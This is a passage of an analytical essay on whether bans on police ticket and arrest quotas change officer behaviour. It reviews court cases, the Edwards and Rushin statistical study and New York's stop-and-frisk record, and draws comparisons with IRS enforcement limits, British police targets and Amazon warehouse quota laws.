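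The city could avoid that second problem by giving one point for every completed stop, whatever the outcome, since the statute expressly allows cities to count stops. It would also have to lower the minimum if it didn't want extra stops. A bill that Land Line reported on in 2021 would have removed stops and written warnings from the permitted points of contact, but the Illinois Municipal Code's *Quotas prohibited* still lets cities evaluate officers on points of contact.

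### Officers who do no work

Police chiefs in Ohio and New Jersey have objected that a broad ban leaves them unable to deal with an officer who does nothing. In the Sparta case, the Illinois chiefs argued that a fair points system must credit the full range of an officer's work, and that leaving out tickets undercuts traffic safety.

In *Brief of Appellee*, the union's lawyer, Voyles (2020), replied that departments could still use points systems and count every kind of contact except tickets. An officer who does no work all month will also have no stops, warnings, arrests or cases, and the city can act on that. Miles's record supports the union's argument, although the city submitted it. If he could meet the minimum with hardly any tickets, the city didn't need to count tickets to tell that he was working.

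The union has the stronger argument about idle officers, but the chiefs have a better case about officers whose main job is traffic enforcement. Without ticket counts, an officer who lets forty speeders off with warnings gets the same score as one who tickets the worst ten and warns the rest. A supervisor would have to review the stops to see the difference, which takes much longer than reading a total.

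The objection is also stronger against wider bans. New Jersey's 2021 bill took away both arrest and ticket counts, though a chief could still see whether an officer answered calls. HB4976 would have removed Illinois's permission to evaluate officers on points of contact, and a chief there might have struggled to discipline an idle officer without facing a lawsuit.

### Who can enforce a ban

Sparta's union had an unusually easy case to prove because the city had put its policy in writing. Even so, the final ruling came almost six years after the ban took effect. Most officers who report a quota describe an informal one and have no document to attach to a complaint. Sometimes emails can serve as evidence instead. Two officers in Richardson, Texas, have sued over an alleged quota, and emails suggest that supervisors there expected officers to reach certain monthly "averages" for arrests and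 tickets.

Under New York's law, a penalized officer can file a grievance and is entitled to the old post and any lost wages. New York City officers filed nine grievances alleging that the department still ran a quota system after the 2010 law. The remedy is only for officers, so a driver who got a pointless ticket can't use it.

A driver may be able to use a quota as evidence in another kind of lawsuit. Thurman King sued the police in Rockford, Michigan, for false arrest after a traffic stop. In 2022 the judge let the case proceed, partly because the department's apparent quota of stops could support his claim that it had a pattern of violating drivers' rights.

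In 2020, Tennessee made it a misdemeanour to violate its quota ban. Ossei-Owusu has proposed that people who impose illegal quotas forfeit their pensions, but Edwards and Rushin found no state that had adopted the idea.

Ohio's attorney general enforces the state's ban and must provide an online complaint form and accept anonymous reports. Anonymity should help officers who fear that complaining could affect their shifts, though in a department of eight people a chief may guess who complained. The attorney general must investigate within a year and hear the department's side, including any claim that it used the counts in a way the law permits. If the attorney general finds that there was a quota, the department is ordered to stop using it. This section of the law provides no fine, and no back pay for an officer who lost a promotion in the meantime.

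## Comparing police behaviour before and after a ban

Officers rarely take a quota to court, so we can't judge from court cases how often bans work. A more direct test is to compare what officers did before and after a ban. Edwards and Rushin did this for four state highway patrols and for New York City, and found little sign that officers stopped or ticketed fewer people afterwards.

### Four highway patrols

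The highway data cover 32.6 million stops by ten state patrols and come from the Stanford Open Policing Project, a public collection of traffic-stop records. Rhode Island and Tennessee banned ticket quotas in June 2010, and Illinois did so in January 2015. Michigan replaced its weaker 1988 law in December 2010. The other six states (Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Montana, Ohio and Washington) had no ban during the study. For each county and month, Edwards and Rushin calculated how many tickets the patrol wrote and what share of its stops ended in a ticket.

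Suppose that tickets per 100 stops rise from 44 to 46 in a state that bans quotas. The ban might have caused this, or something might have changed everywhere, such as how many drivers use their phones. If the rate fell from 44 to 41 over the same months in states without a ban, then the state with the ban ended up 5 points higher than we would have expected. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from another: 2 − (−3) = 5. As an equation:

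outcome = α + β × ban + county effect + month effect + error

"Ban" is 1 in counties where a ban is in force and 0 elsewhere. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, the month effect accounts for changes that affected all counties at once, and β is the estimated effect of the ban. The method assumes that ticket rates in the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without the bans, as they roughly did in the years before.

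This simple version can go wrong when states pass their laws at different times. It might compare Illinois with Tennessee in 2015, for example, when Tennessee already had a ban. Edwards and Rushin also compared each state that passed a ban only with the six that had none, from three years before its law to three years after, and pooled the results. They also ran a Mundlak regression, which estimates a separate effect for each group of states in each year and then averages them.

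| Estimated change after a ban | Simple version | Pooled comparisons | Mundlak regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets per county per month | +54 | +295 | +391 |
| Tickets per 100 stops | +5.0 | +5.2 | +6.8 |
| Tickets per 100 stops, without Michigan | +5.0 | +7.1 | +7.8 |
| Stops that turned up contraband, per 100 (Illinois and Rhode Island only) | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Without accounting for the bans, about 44% of stops in the data ended in a ticket, so a rise of 5 to 7 percentage points is fairly large. Part of that rise comes from the comparison states, where the rate fell gradually while it rose slowly in the states with bans.

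The estimates for ticket counts are less reliable than those for tickets per stop. The data work out to very roughly 1,000 stops and 450 tickets per county per month, so the three estimates imply a rise in tickets of between 12% and 87%. More traffic or more troopers would also raise the count. Edwards and Rushin prefer tickets per stop for this reason, and their three methods nearly agree on that measure.

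### Four real laws and 500 invented ones

All of these increases in ticketing are statistically significant in Edwards and Rushin's tables, so chance alone should rarely produce them. But the study has only four changes in the law, despite covering tens of thousands of county-months. If a new commander who disliked warnings had taken over the Tennessee patrol in the summer of 2010, tickets would have gone up in every county in the state at once, and the increase would have looked like an effect of the ban. Adding more counties wouldn't help. The study's standard errors account for similarities between months in the same county, but not for the fact that patrol officers across a state answer to the same headquarters. Edwards and Rushin also used a resampling method to account for the small number of laws, and the results remained significant.

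Edwards and Rushin then ran a placebo test, giving the states random ban dates and rerunning the analysis 500 times. They tested whether the real estimate differed from the average of the 500 placebo estimates. That average is very precise, so even an ordinary estimate will usually show a statistically significant difference from it. A more useful figure is the share of placebo estimates at least as large as the real one. If invented bans often produce a rise that large, the real bans may have had no effect.

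We can estimate the missing share from the published t-statistics. If this was a standard t-test, the t-statistic is the gap between the real estimate and the placebo average, divided by the placebos' standard deviation over √500. Dividing the t-statistic by √500, which is about 22.4, therefore gives the gap in standard deviations. For tickets per stop, that is

14.7 / 22.4 ≈ 0.66

If the placebo results follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the invented bans showed an increase in tickets per stop at least as large as the real bans did. The share is about 35% for ticket counts and nearly half for contraband. Researchers usually want this share to be below 5%.

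These shares are rough. Some random dates must have fallen close to the real ones, so their estimates include part of any real effect, which makes the test too strict. The appendix gives the real estimate for tickets per stop as 3 points, but the main results give 5. Using 5 would lower the share from a quarter to a little under a fifth, which is still far too high to rule out chance.

So the study doesn't establish that bans increase ticketing, or that they fail to reduce it. If chance can move the ticket rate by several points, it could also hide a real fall of a few points. The study does show that no large drop in ticketing followed when four states banned ticket quotas.

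Even a precise finding of no change would be hard to interpret, because nobody has confirmed that these patrols had quotas before the ban. Edwards and Rushin found a press report that Illinois police sometimes had to write 100 tickets a month before the ban, and a Michigan trooper's description of a quota system there. They found no records of how many supervisors used quotas or how high they set them. A patrol's behaviour would stay the same after a ban if it had never had a quota, or if its sergeants replaced the number with a hint. Some patrols may also have dropped their quotas while the legislature was still debating the bill, which would put part of the change in the "before" period.

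### Why a move from tickets to arrests does not fit

Illinois, Michigan and Tennessee banned only ticket quotas, so supervisors there might have started demanding arrests or stops instead. Edwards and Rushin doubted this explanation because tickets went up and stops did not appear to change.

There is little evidence on arrests. Edwards and Rushin refer to an increase in arrests, but their main results contain no arrest figures. The appendix gives an estimated rise of 1.5 points in the arrest rate, but the invented bans produced a larger average rise of 2.2 points, so there may have been no increase. It also gives a fall in stops of about 26 per county per month, or very roughly 3%.

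A shift in pressure from tickets to stops fits the evidence even less well, because the share of stops that ended in a ticket rose. A trooper under pressure to make stops would pull over more drivers for trivial reasons and let many go with a warning, which would lower that share.

A higher ticket rate needn't mean harsher policing, because tickets per stop can rise without any driver getting an extra ticket. Suppose a trooper makes 100 stops and writes 44 tickets. If the trooper no longer pulls over 12 of the drivers who would have got a warning, 44 of the remaining 88 stops end in a ticket, which raises the rate from 44% to 50%. This would be an improvement, because 12 people avoided a pointless stop. It can't be the whole explanation here, since the estimated number of tickets also rose.

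Edwards and Rushin suggest that active officers may have treated the old quotas as a limit. Chance is at least as good an explanation for the rise, because tests using invented laws easily produced a similar one.

### More contraband per stop

To test whether the bans had improved the quality of stops, Edwards and Rushin used the hit rate, a measure from research on racial profiling. The hit rate is usually the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons. If officers search one group of drivers on weaker grounds than another, searches of that group should find contraband less often. Likewise, officers who stop and search people to meet a quota should find contraband less often than officers who act on real suspicion.

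Only Illinois and Rhode Island recorded contraband finds. In the data as a whole, police found contraband in about 5.7 of every thousand stops. The bans were associated with another three to five finds per thousand. Edwards and Rushin call this effect quite small in practice, but it is more than half the overall rate.

Their figure is a share of all stops, however, not of searches. Suppose a patrol searches 20 cars in every thousand stops and finds contraband in 6 of them. It could raise its finds to 9 by choosing the same number of cars more carefully, or by searching 30 cars chosen no more carefully than before. Supporters of a ban would hope for the first, since the second means ten more drivers have their cars searched and seven of those searches find nothing. To know which happened, we would need the number of searches before and after the ban.

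Dropping pointless stops can't explain much of the increase. Officers would have to cut their stops by about a third, while finding the same amount of contraband, to raise the rate from 0.57% to 0.87%, and nothing in the data suggests a cut that large. They must have either chosen better whom to stop or searched more often.

I would not put much weight on the result. Illinois recorded 25 times as many stops as Rhode Island and has far more counties, so the result mostly reflects Illinois. The invented bans also produced an average rise two-thirds as large as the real one. The measure is still useful for studying a future ban, because it can detect an improvement that a count of tickets would miss.

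### New York before and after its 2010 law

The highway study has a comparison group but no direct evidence of pressure. There is direct evidence from New York, where officers recorded their supervisors and a federal court examined how the department used its numbers, but no similar city offers a comparison.

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, began recording in 2008. According to Auerbach's *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?* (2017), he recorded a supervisor telling officers to write five tickets a week each for seat belts, mobile phones, double parking and parking at bus stops. Adhyl Polanco worked in a Bronx precinct that expected "20 and one". GBH's *Despite Laws and Lawsuits, Quota-Based Policing Lingers* (2015) reported that he recorded a man he identified as a sergeant threatening to raise the number to 25 and one the next week, or 35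 and one, until the officer decided to quit and deliver pizzas.

Ticket quotas were already illegal in New York when the *Village Voice*, a local newspaper, published an account of Schoolcraft's recordings in May 2010. In 2006 an arbitrator had ordered the city to stop using a ticket quota after the commander of the 75th Precinct told officers in a memo to write ten tickets a month. In August 2010 the state extended its ban to quotas for arrests and stops, including stops of pedestrians.

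James Hall, the department's chief of patrol, gave the instruction to avoid specific numbers in a memorandum. As Edwards and Rushin recount, Hall wrote that the department had always prohibited explicit numbers, and that the law explicitly barred only discussing them and punishing officers for missing them. A 2011 order on the department's "performance goals", known as "Quest for Excellence", required supervisors to assess each officer's productivity on the 7th, 14th and 21st of the month and to rate the officer as effective or ineffective at the end of the month. Managers then rated the supervisors every quarter.

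Michael Marino, a deputy chief who had once set a quota as commander of the 75th Precinct, testified in 2013 that nothing in the department authorised commanders to set numerical goals. But in testimony in the court file of *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al* (2013), he agreed that an officer who missed a goal could get a low evaluation and be transferred out of the command.

Marino was testifying in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a lawsuit by Black and Hispanic New Yorkers over "stop and frisk", the practice of stopping pedestrians on suspicion and often patting them down for weapons. The case was about whether the stops were constitutional, and the evidence included the pressure on officers. The plaintiffs also relied on audio which, according to The Nation's *New York's Police Union Worked With the NYPD to Set Arrest Quotas*, confirmed that the officers' union had cooperated in setting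 arrest quotas.

After the trial, Scheindlin's *Floyd Liability Opinion* (2013) reported 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Of these, 6% led to an arrest, 6% to a summons and 88% to no further action. Officers frisked about half of the people they stopped, and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of stops for which the officer named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% to 36%. Scheindlin concluded that at least 200,000 stops had lacked reasonable suspicion and that the city was liable for violating the plaintiffs' rights. In a passage that Edwards and Rushin quote, she called the department's use of performance goals "a predictable formula for producing unjustified stops".

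Stops did not fall immediately after the 2010 law. Officers made 314,000 stops in 2004 and 686,000 in 2011, the first full year after the law. The number fell steeply only from about 2012, when thousands of people marched against stop and frisk and the *Floyd* case was drawing public attention.

To measure these changes, Edwards and Rushin used quarterly stop counts from 98 precincts and other police districts. They had no comparison city, so they split the years into four periods and estimated how fast stops were rising or falling in each. Their simplest model fits a separate straight line to each period. In the other three, each line begins where the last one ended, and two of these also allow the lines to curve. In the table, +26.8 means a typical precinct made about 27 more stops each quarter than in the quarter before.

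| Period | Separate lines | Joined lines | Joined curves (quadratic) | Joined curves (cubic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2010 law | +26.8 | +25.6 | +2.8 | +9.1 |
| After the law | +18.5 | −21.8 | −40.4 | +1.4 |
| During the protests | −125.0 | −214.9 | −180.0 | −105.0 |
| After the *Floyd* judgment | −2.9 | −3.8 | −8.0 | −8.3 |

The models give different results for the period that matters most for the ban, between the law and the protests. With separate lines, stops kept rising after the law, though more slowly. With joined lines, they fell by about 22 per precinct each quarter, and with the cubic curve they barely changed. The difference probably comes from joining the lines. The protests came less than two years after the law, and a line that has to meet the steep fall of 2012 will tend to slope downwards beforehand. The law may therefore have slowed the growth in stops or even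 started a decline. In all four models, the drop during the protests was much larger.

The data must also be missing some stops, because they contain just under 4 million from 2004 to early 2023, fewer than the 4.4 million that Scheindlin counted up to the middle of 2012.

Nathaniel Bronstein's 2015 study of the same law drew partly on interviews with former New York officers. By Edwards and Rushin's account, he found that the ban had little apparent effect on the number of stops, tickets or arrests. He also examined case outcomes at defendants' first court appearances. If officers had stopped making arrests and writing tickets just to reach a number, judges should have had fewer weak cases to dismiss, or to set aside on the understanding that they would be dismissed later. He found no such decline. This measure usefully supplements the hit rate because it also covers cases in which nobody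 was searched.

Reports of pressure continued after the *Floyd* judgment. *The Early Bird Gets the Worm* (Cauley, 2018) cites a 2016 police union survey in which 89% of members said that supervisors mandated quotas. The union was campaigning against quotas at the time, so its survey may overstate the problem, but the figure is far above the roughly 37% that Pew found nationally that year. In June 2018 a Manhattan lieutenant texted sergeants that headquarters was about to review the precinct's traffic enforcement, and told them to have their officers focus on violations such as speeding and phone use. The lieutenant's boss was going to face questions about the precinct's numbers, and that pressure was passed down the ranks. The Appeal published the messages in *NYPD Commander’s Text Messages Show How the Quota System Persists*.

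New York therefore comes closer than the highway patrols to showing pressure continuing after a ban. Some supervisors set numerical targets before 2010, and afterwards the department still counted activity and penalised officers for having too little. The fall in street stops doesn't show that this pressure had gone, because protests and a lawsuit gave the department's leaders a reason to want fewer stops regardless of the quota law.

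### Ticketing by day of the month

Many drivers believe that police write more tickets at the end of the month to meet quotas. If that were true, ticket dates could reveal a hidden quota without recordings. Researchers have looked for such a pattern three times in the data discussed here and found a different pattern each time.

Auerbach studied parking and traffic tickets from Schoolcraft's old precinct in 2014 and 2015, several years after the ban. Officers there wrote 6% more tickets per day in the second half of the month than in the first. Crashes stayed flat, so there probably wasn't more traffic or worse driving. But once Auerbach adjusted for crashes, weekdays, holidays and the time of year, ticket counts no longer differed significantly between the four review periods within the month.

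Auerbach then looked at whether officers responded to how they compared with their colleagues. Officers who had written five tickets fewer than their precinct's typical officer in one review period wrote tickets at a rate 10% above average in the next. Those who had been level with the typical officer wrote them at 20% below the average rate, and those who had been five ahead at 30% below. The paper describes the typical officer as the median, but its published code uses the mean, which a few very active officers pull upwards, so more officers count as "behind" than the paper suggests.

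Some of this could be chance. An officer who wrote few tickets last week will probably write more this week, even if nobody is watching. Auerbach's model allows for this by estimating each officer's usual rate, but it doesn't account for what the officers were assigned to do. Someone who spends one week in court and the next on traffic duty would also seem to catch up. Auerbach thinks schedules are unlikely to change in step with the review dates, which is reasonable, though nobody has checked this against the rosters.

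If the pattern is real, officers who are behind speed up and those who are ahead slow down, which looks more like trying to meet a moving target than competing for first place.

Cauley found the opposite pattern in about five million street stops from 2003 to 2016. Compared with the first two weeks of the month, the last two had 10.1% fewer arrests, 6.9% fewer summonses and 3.3% fewer stops that led to neither. Cauley argues that officers work hard early in the month because they can't be sure how many offences they will come across, then ease off once they are sure of meeting their monthly goal.

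Another possibility is that crime is higher early in the month, because most welfare payments arrive then and some people spend them on drugs or alcohol. Cauley tested this by comparing precincts with different numbers of welfare recipients, and found no clear difference in their monthly cycles. The cycle was also stronger for stops that officers initiated themselves, and late in the month officers became less likely to stop physically larger people, who might be harder to deal with. This supports the idea that officers were choosing when to work hard. But the main figures combine the years before and after the 2010 law, so they can't show whether the law changed police behaviour.

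Only Edwards and Rushin compared the monthly pattern before and after a ban. Before the bans, daily tickets in their four highway states rose until about the 20th of the month and then fell. Afterwards, they stayed roughly level until the last few days. We would expect this if troopers had been writing fewer tickets once they met a monthly quota, and the bans had removed that quota. However, the change was not statistically significant, and the timing of stops did not obviously change.

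A monthly quota could explain a rush of tickets at the end of the month, a rush at the start or a peak on the 20th, so none of these patterns is good evidence of a quota. Individual officers' monthly totals would be a better test. If a department requires fifteen tickets, unusually many officers should finish the month with exactly fifteen, and an effective ban should shrink that cluster. Edwards and Rushin couldn't run this test because they lacked reliable officer identifiers.

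### Stops that leave the record

All of these studies depend on officers recording what they do. New York's officers did not fill in the required form for every stop, which is one reason Scheindlin thought the true number of unlawful stops was above 200,000. If a ban or a scandal makes a high count embarrassing, officers can lower it by making fewer stops or by reporting fewer of the stops they make.

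In March 2024, plainclothes Chicago police officers stopped Dexter Reed over an alleged seat belt violation and killed him in an exchange of gunfire. After a public outcry, the department's leaders promised to address the number of traffic stops, which Illinois law requires police to report to the state. Sabino (2026), in *Chicago Police Promised to ‘Fix’ Secret Traffic Stops*, an investigation by the news sites Bolts and Injustice Watch, found that monthly stops had fallen by tens of thousands since Reed's death, but that the department was failing to report a larger share of them. An earlier investigation by the same newsrooms had found that more than a third of stops, about 200,000 in a year, went unreported. By July 2026 the share was more than half, a year after a police official had told the city council that a fix was on the way.

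A change of that size can badly distort a comparison. Suppose Chicago's police had made as many stops as before, but the unreported share had risen from a third to a half. For every 300 stops, the state would have received 150 reports instead of 200, so its count would have fallen by a quarter. Since actual stops also fell, the state's figures would exaggerate the decline.

Chicago's leaders were responding to a killing, not a quota ban, and the missing reports don't prove that anyone was hiding stops. Bad software or neglected paperwork may have caused the gaps. But missing reports would affect a study of a ban in the same way whatever caused them.

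Unreported stops would also affect rates. A ticket leaves a record with the court, but a stop that ends in a spoken warning may leave none if the officer doesn't report it. If a trooper makes 100 stops, writes 44 tickets and fails to report 12 of the warnings, the ticket rate rises from 44% to 50%, just as it would if those 12 stops had never happened. Contraband finds per reported stop would rise too. Nobody has shown that this happened in Edwards and Rushin's four states, but it could produce both of their main results without any change in how troopers treated drivers. Anyone evaluating a ban should therefore compare reported stops with a record that doesn't depend on the officer's paperwork, such as radio logs or body-camera footage.

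## Checking the same question in tax collection, British policing, warehouses and banking

None of the police studies both confirmed that a quota existed and reliably measured what officers did after it ended. The same question arises whenever someone withdraws a numerical target, and some of those cases are better documented.

### Tax collection

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes in the United States. When someone doesn't pay, its staff can take money from a bank account or wages (a levy), register a legal claim on the person's property (a lien) or take the property itself (a seizure). After a series of hearings on how the IRS treated taxpayers, Congress enacted the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act on 22 July 1998, according to its audit office, GAO.

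Section 1204 of the act restricts how managers evaluate their staff, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) must check compliance every year. According to TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), managers may not use any "record of tax enforcement results", such as dollars collected, fraud referrals or the number of seizures, to evaluate an employee or to impose or suggest a goal. They may still review a single case and judge whether the employee made a sound decision.

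Section 1204 is much broader than most police quota laws. An IRS manager can break it without naming a number, and giving the totals even a little weight is a violation. But the act didn't change the metric, and the IRS went on counting its levies and seizures.

The rule was older than the act. In fiscal years 1996 and 1997, IRS directors were already certifying every quarter whether managers had misused enforcement totals, and they reported few violations. GAO's *IRS Personnel Administration* (1998) estimated that about 9% of workers had received evaluations that violated the agency's revised guidance. In a GAO survey described in Government Executive's *IRS managers said to misuse performance measures* (1998), about 75% of front-line employees thought that managers considered enforcement results when writing evaluations.

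Both figures can be right, because a manager can leave the totals out of the written evaluation and still consider them when choosing the grade. Some employees may also have suspected their managers of this without good reason. Either way, the certifications had missed most of what GAO found, so a rule that relied on managers to report themselves had not worked well.

### What the tax auditors check

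By September 2024, section 1204 covered 37,062 employees. For its 2025 audit, TIGTA ran software over 3,598 of their evaluations from fiscal year 2024 to find risky terms such as "lien", "levy" and "seizure", including terms preceded by a number. The software flagged 766 uses in 441 evaluations. Auditors read the flagged passages and found no violations, compared with 12, 13 and 7 in the three previous years.

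Zero out of 3,598 is a good result, but the evaluations came from only three units: Appeals, the Taxpayer Advocate Service and the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division. Together these have about 11% of the employees section 1204 covers. Appeals hears disputes and the Taxpayer Advocate helps people having trouble with the agency, so managers there have little reason to press for more seizures. The search left out the Small Business/Self-Employed Division, which has half of the covered employees, and Criminal Investigation.

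A word search also can't detect a manager who praises "outstanding results" and means dollars collected, or one who silently gives the better grade to whoever collected more.

Managers still certify their own compliance every quarter. In the 17,884 certifications they completed for fiscal year 2024, TIGTA identified 874 answers that pointed to possible misuse of enforcement totals. Only 6 had a matching report in the system where managers must record a violation. The IRS said managers had misunderstood the questions in 746 of the other 868 cases, and it attributed much of the rest to technical faults and mistaken assignments.

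The explanation is believable because one question asks managers to agree that they did *not* use the totals, and the next asks them to answer "yes" if they found that someone may have. A manager rushing through the form could easily answer one wrong. But if about one certification in twenty is a false alarm, nobody will notice a few real reports among them. TIGTA recommended clearer questions, and the IRS agreed to write them.

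### How much of the fall in seizures the ban explains

IRS enforcement dropped so far in the late 1990s that section 1204 looks like the strongest example of a ban that worked. *IRS Collection Enforcement* (2002), by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, gives yearly totals from the agency's internal reports.

| Fiscal year | Seizures | Levies (thousands) | Liens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
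| 1992 | 11,033 | 3,253 | 1,453 |
| 1996 | 10,449 | 3,109 | 750 |
| 1997 | 10,090 | 3,659 | 544 |
| 1998 | 2,307 | 2,503 | 383 |
| 1999 | 161 | 504 | 168 |
| 2000 | 174 | 220 | 288 |
| 2001 | 255 | 447 | 428 |

Between 1997 and 1999, seizures fell by 98%, levies by 86% and liens by 69%. Levies fell by more than half again in 2000.

More than half of the eventual fall in seizures came before the act became law, which makes it hard to credit the act with the fall. Fiscal year 1998 ended on 30 September, ten weeks after the act became law. If staff had kept seizing property at the 1997 rate until the act became law and then stopped completely, the year's total would have been about 8,100. The actual total was 2,307. The hearings may have made staff cautious, or the IRS may have tightened its own rules first, since GAO mentions revised guidance.

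Liens are even weaker evidence, because they had already fallen by 63% between 1992 and 1997. The fall in levies fits the timing of the act better, since about a third of it came in fiscal year 1998 and the rest afterwards.

Even for levies, it is hard to separate the effect of section 1204 from the effects of other changes. Government Executive's *IRS reforms hurt bottom line* (1999) listed other causes: the act gave taxpayers broader rights, made collection agents more accountable for their cases and increased the punishments for violating taxpayers' rights. The new rules confused agents and somewhat frightened them, and the agency's workforce was shrinking. In July 1999 the IRS commissioner, Charles Rossotti, predicted that audits and collection actions would be 30 to 40% lower that year than two years before, but levies fell by more than twice that.

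The new punishments matter most here because they discouraged seizures. An agent who seized a car risked discipline for a mistake in the procedure, and could avoid that risk by leaving the car alone. With those rules in place, seizures would fall even if managers still secretly rewarded high totals.

GAO's *IRS Seizures* gives another reason to doubt that the agency stopped making only pointless seizures. It examined a sample from fiscal year 1997 and found mixed results overall, but also that the seizures had targeted the more noncompliant taxpayers. If even half of that year's 10,090 seizures were justified, a drop to 161 means that staff stopped making nearly all of the justified ones too.

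Levies doubled between 2000 and 2001, and liens in 2001 were two and a half times their 1999 level, while seizures stayed close to zero. Section 1204 hadn't changed, so the increases also suggest that other causes were at work.

Some collection work may have shifted from enforcement to payment plans. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2015) objected that people had focused far more on the fall in enforcement actions than on the agency's efforts to collect money by offering more payment options. The agency doesn't need to levy a taxpayer who agrees to pay in instalments. Such a shift would be an improvement, but it would look like weaker enforcement in a count of levies.

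"Pressure removed" is still the best description of the tax case, but the written evaluations support it better than the seizures do. GAO estimated in 1998 that about one worker in eleven had an evaluation that broke the rules. *Further Improvements Are Needed in Processes That Control and Report Misuse* (2000), an early TIGTA audit, found that most evaluations complied, and TIGTA's recent audits have found a handful of violations a year or none. Managers have largely stopped writing the totals down, though it is less certain that they have stopped thinking about them.

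### British policing

In 2010 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, abolished the last national targets for police forces in England and Wales, which concerned public confidence and response times. But the British government never forbade police targets. Forces could still set their own, and so could the elected police and crime commissioners who now choose local priorities. According to the Police Foundation (2019), the idea behind the new system was that the public could elect another commissioner if it disliked what the current one was doing.

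Five years later May asked Irene Curtis, a chief superintendent who led the Police Superintendents' Association, to find out whether targets had survived at local level. In *The use of targets in policing*, Curtis (2015) acknowledged having criticised targets publicly for years, in line with May's speeches. Curtis wrote to every force, visited 13 of them and ran an online survey that drew more than 6,000 responses. Anyone in the police could answer, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to, and Curtis warned against treating the results as representative. The survey can show that local targets existed but not how common they were.

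Most forces had dropped hard numerical targets, but there were some large exceptions. The mayor's office in London had told the Metropolitan Police to cut key neighbourhood crimes by 20%, raise public confidence by 20% and cut costs by 20%. One commissioner elsewhere wanted violent crime to fall by 40% within five years. One force had dropped its targets and then brought some back.

Supervisors further down the ranks often still set targets. A few forces told Curtis they knew about this, some couldn't be sure, and others were confident it wasn't happening. Many survey responses described examples. In some forces, the number of arrests and stop-searches was still a basic measure of a front-line officer's performance. A chief inspector admitted to chasing figures and added that "as long as numbers go in the right direction I don't care."

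The government scrapped national targets for police response times in 2010, but the review found that many forces believed they still existed, and many kept the old limits of 15 minutes for the most urgent calls and 60 minutes for the next grade. A constable told the review that control room staff were so afraid of missing a limit that they would send officers to a lowest-grade call ahead of one where somebody was at real risk. In those forces, the targets stayed in effect after they were abolished because the time limits and the fear of missing them remained.

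Elsewhere the pressure had moved to other measures. A sergeant said that managers had replaced the general response targets with measures for burglary, robbery and domestic abuse. Officers now went to those calls first, even when another call was more dangerous. Some forces and commissioners aimed to rank in the top ten or top quarter of similar forces. A force could rise in the ranking just because others did worse, as in the tournaments that Lazear and Rosen modelled.

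Politicians created some of the pressure without meaning to set a target. Curtis found that when the Home Secretary talked about the need to cut crime, some officers took it to mean that recorded crime had to fall within twelve months. That gave them a reason to leave crimes out of the records, which was also one of the main complaints about the old targets.

Some forces did more than drop their targets. In Gwent, in south Wales, the chief constable told middle and junior managers not to bring back unofficial targets, and the commissioner publicly agreed. For managers' meetings, analysts replaced tables that turned red or green each month with charts that separated real changes from random variation, and they reported only the changes that deserved attention. Managers have less reason to shout at staff when a small rise in burglaries isn't marked in red. Curtis gives no figures for what Gwent's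 officers did differently, but forces that had dropped targets generally said that crime recording had become more honest and that performance fluctuated less.

Nationally, the pressure continued without being stated, and in some forces it moved to other measures. Curtis concluded that removing targets was not enough, because habits from the old system had become entrenched. Crest Advisory, a consultancy, later discussed government plans to bring back national crime targets, probably for serious violence.

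### Warehouses

California's warehouse law, which took effect in January 2022, lets employers set quotas but requires them to disclose them. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, a large warehouse employer must give each worker a written description of every quota and of what could happen to someone who misses it. The employer can't discipline a worker for missing a quota that it hasn't disclosed, or one that leaves no time for meals, rest breaks, using the toilet or working safely.

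In May 2024 California's labour commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon's spokesperson told KQED that the company doesn't have fixed quotas and evaluates each person over a long period in relation to the whole site's performance (*California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*).

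The law defines a quota as a standard that requires a worker to "perform at a specified productivity speed, or perform a quantified number of tasks" within a set time, with possible penalties for falling short. Amazon's case that its practice falls outside this definition rests on the words "specified" and "quantified", because nobody can state the required speed in advance if a worker's standing depends on how fast everyone else works. California's legislature also left out any mention of comparisons between workers, which Illinois included in its law on police tickets.

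In the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024), García-Brower's office argued that the law covers any work a person must do at a specified speed or face discipline. García-Brower called Amazon's peer comparison "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent. Carrie Stone, a worker quoted by CalMatters (2024), described something that sounds more like an ordinary quota. She said anyone who didn't handle a certain number of items a day and meet their rate would get a write-up or a "verbal coaching".

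Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers disciplines the slowest 5% each week, and this week the cut-off is 80 items an hour. Everyone hears about it and speeds up by 10 items an hour. Under a fixed quota of 80, the warehouse would now discipline nobody. Because it disciplines the slowest 5%, the cut-off rises to 90 and it still disciplines 50 people. The workers are under at least as much pressure as a quota would put on them, and they can't find out what speed is safe.

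Amazon has the stronger argument about the law's wording, but García-Brower's reading better fits its purpose. At any moment, a worker below a certain speed risks discipline, and Amazon has the data to calculate that speed. If Amazon wins, any employer could avoid the law by grading its workers against one another. But if Amazon loses, disclosure may not help the workers much, because a notice with the instruction "don't be among the slowest" would be accurate but almost uninformative.

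Amazon appealed and was waiting for a hearing in 2024. No ruling appears to have been published since, so California's courts have yet to decide whether peer comparison counts as a quota.

The same dispute is under way in Minnesota, which has a similar law. Inspectors visited Amazon's Shakopee warehouse between October 2023 and February 2024. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Citation and Notification of Penalty* (2024) alleges that workers had to meet a quota for selecting, stowing and packaging products without first getting a written copy of it. In July 2025, Amazon was still appealing the citation and still denied using fixed quotas, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Amazon’s Shakopee warehouse, new state law puts spotlight on worker safety* (2025).

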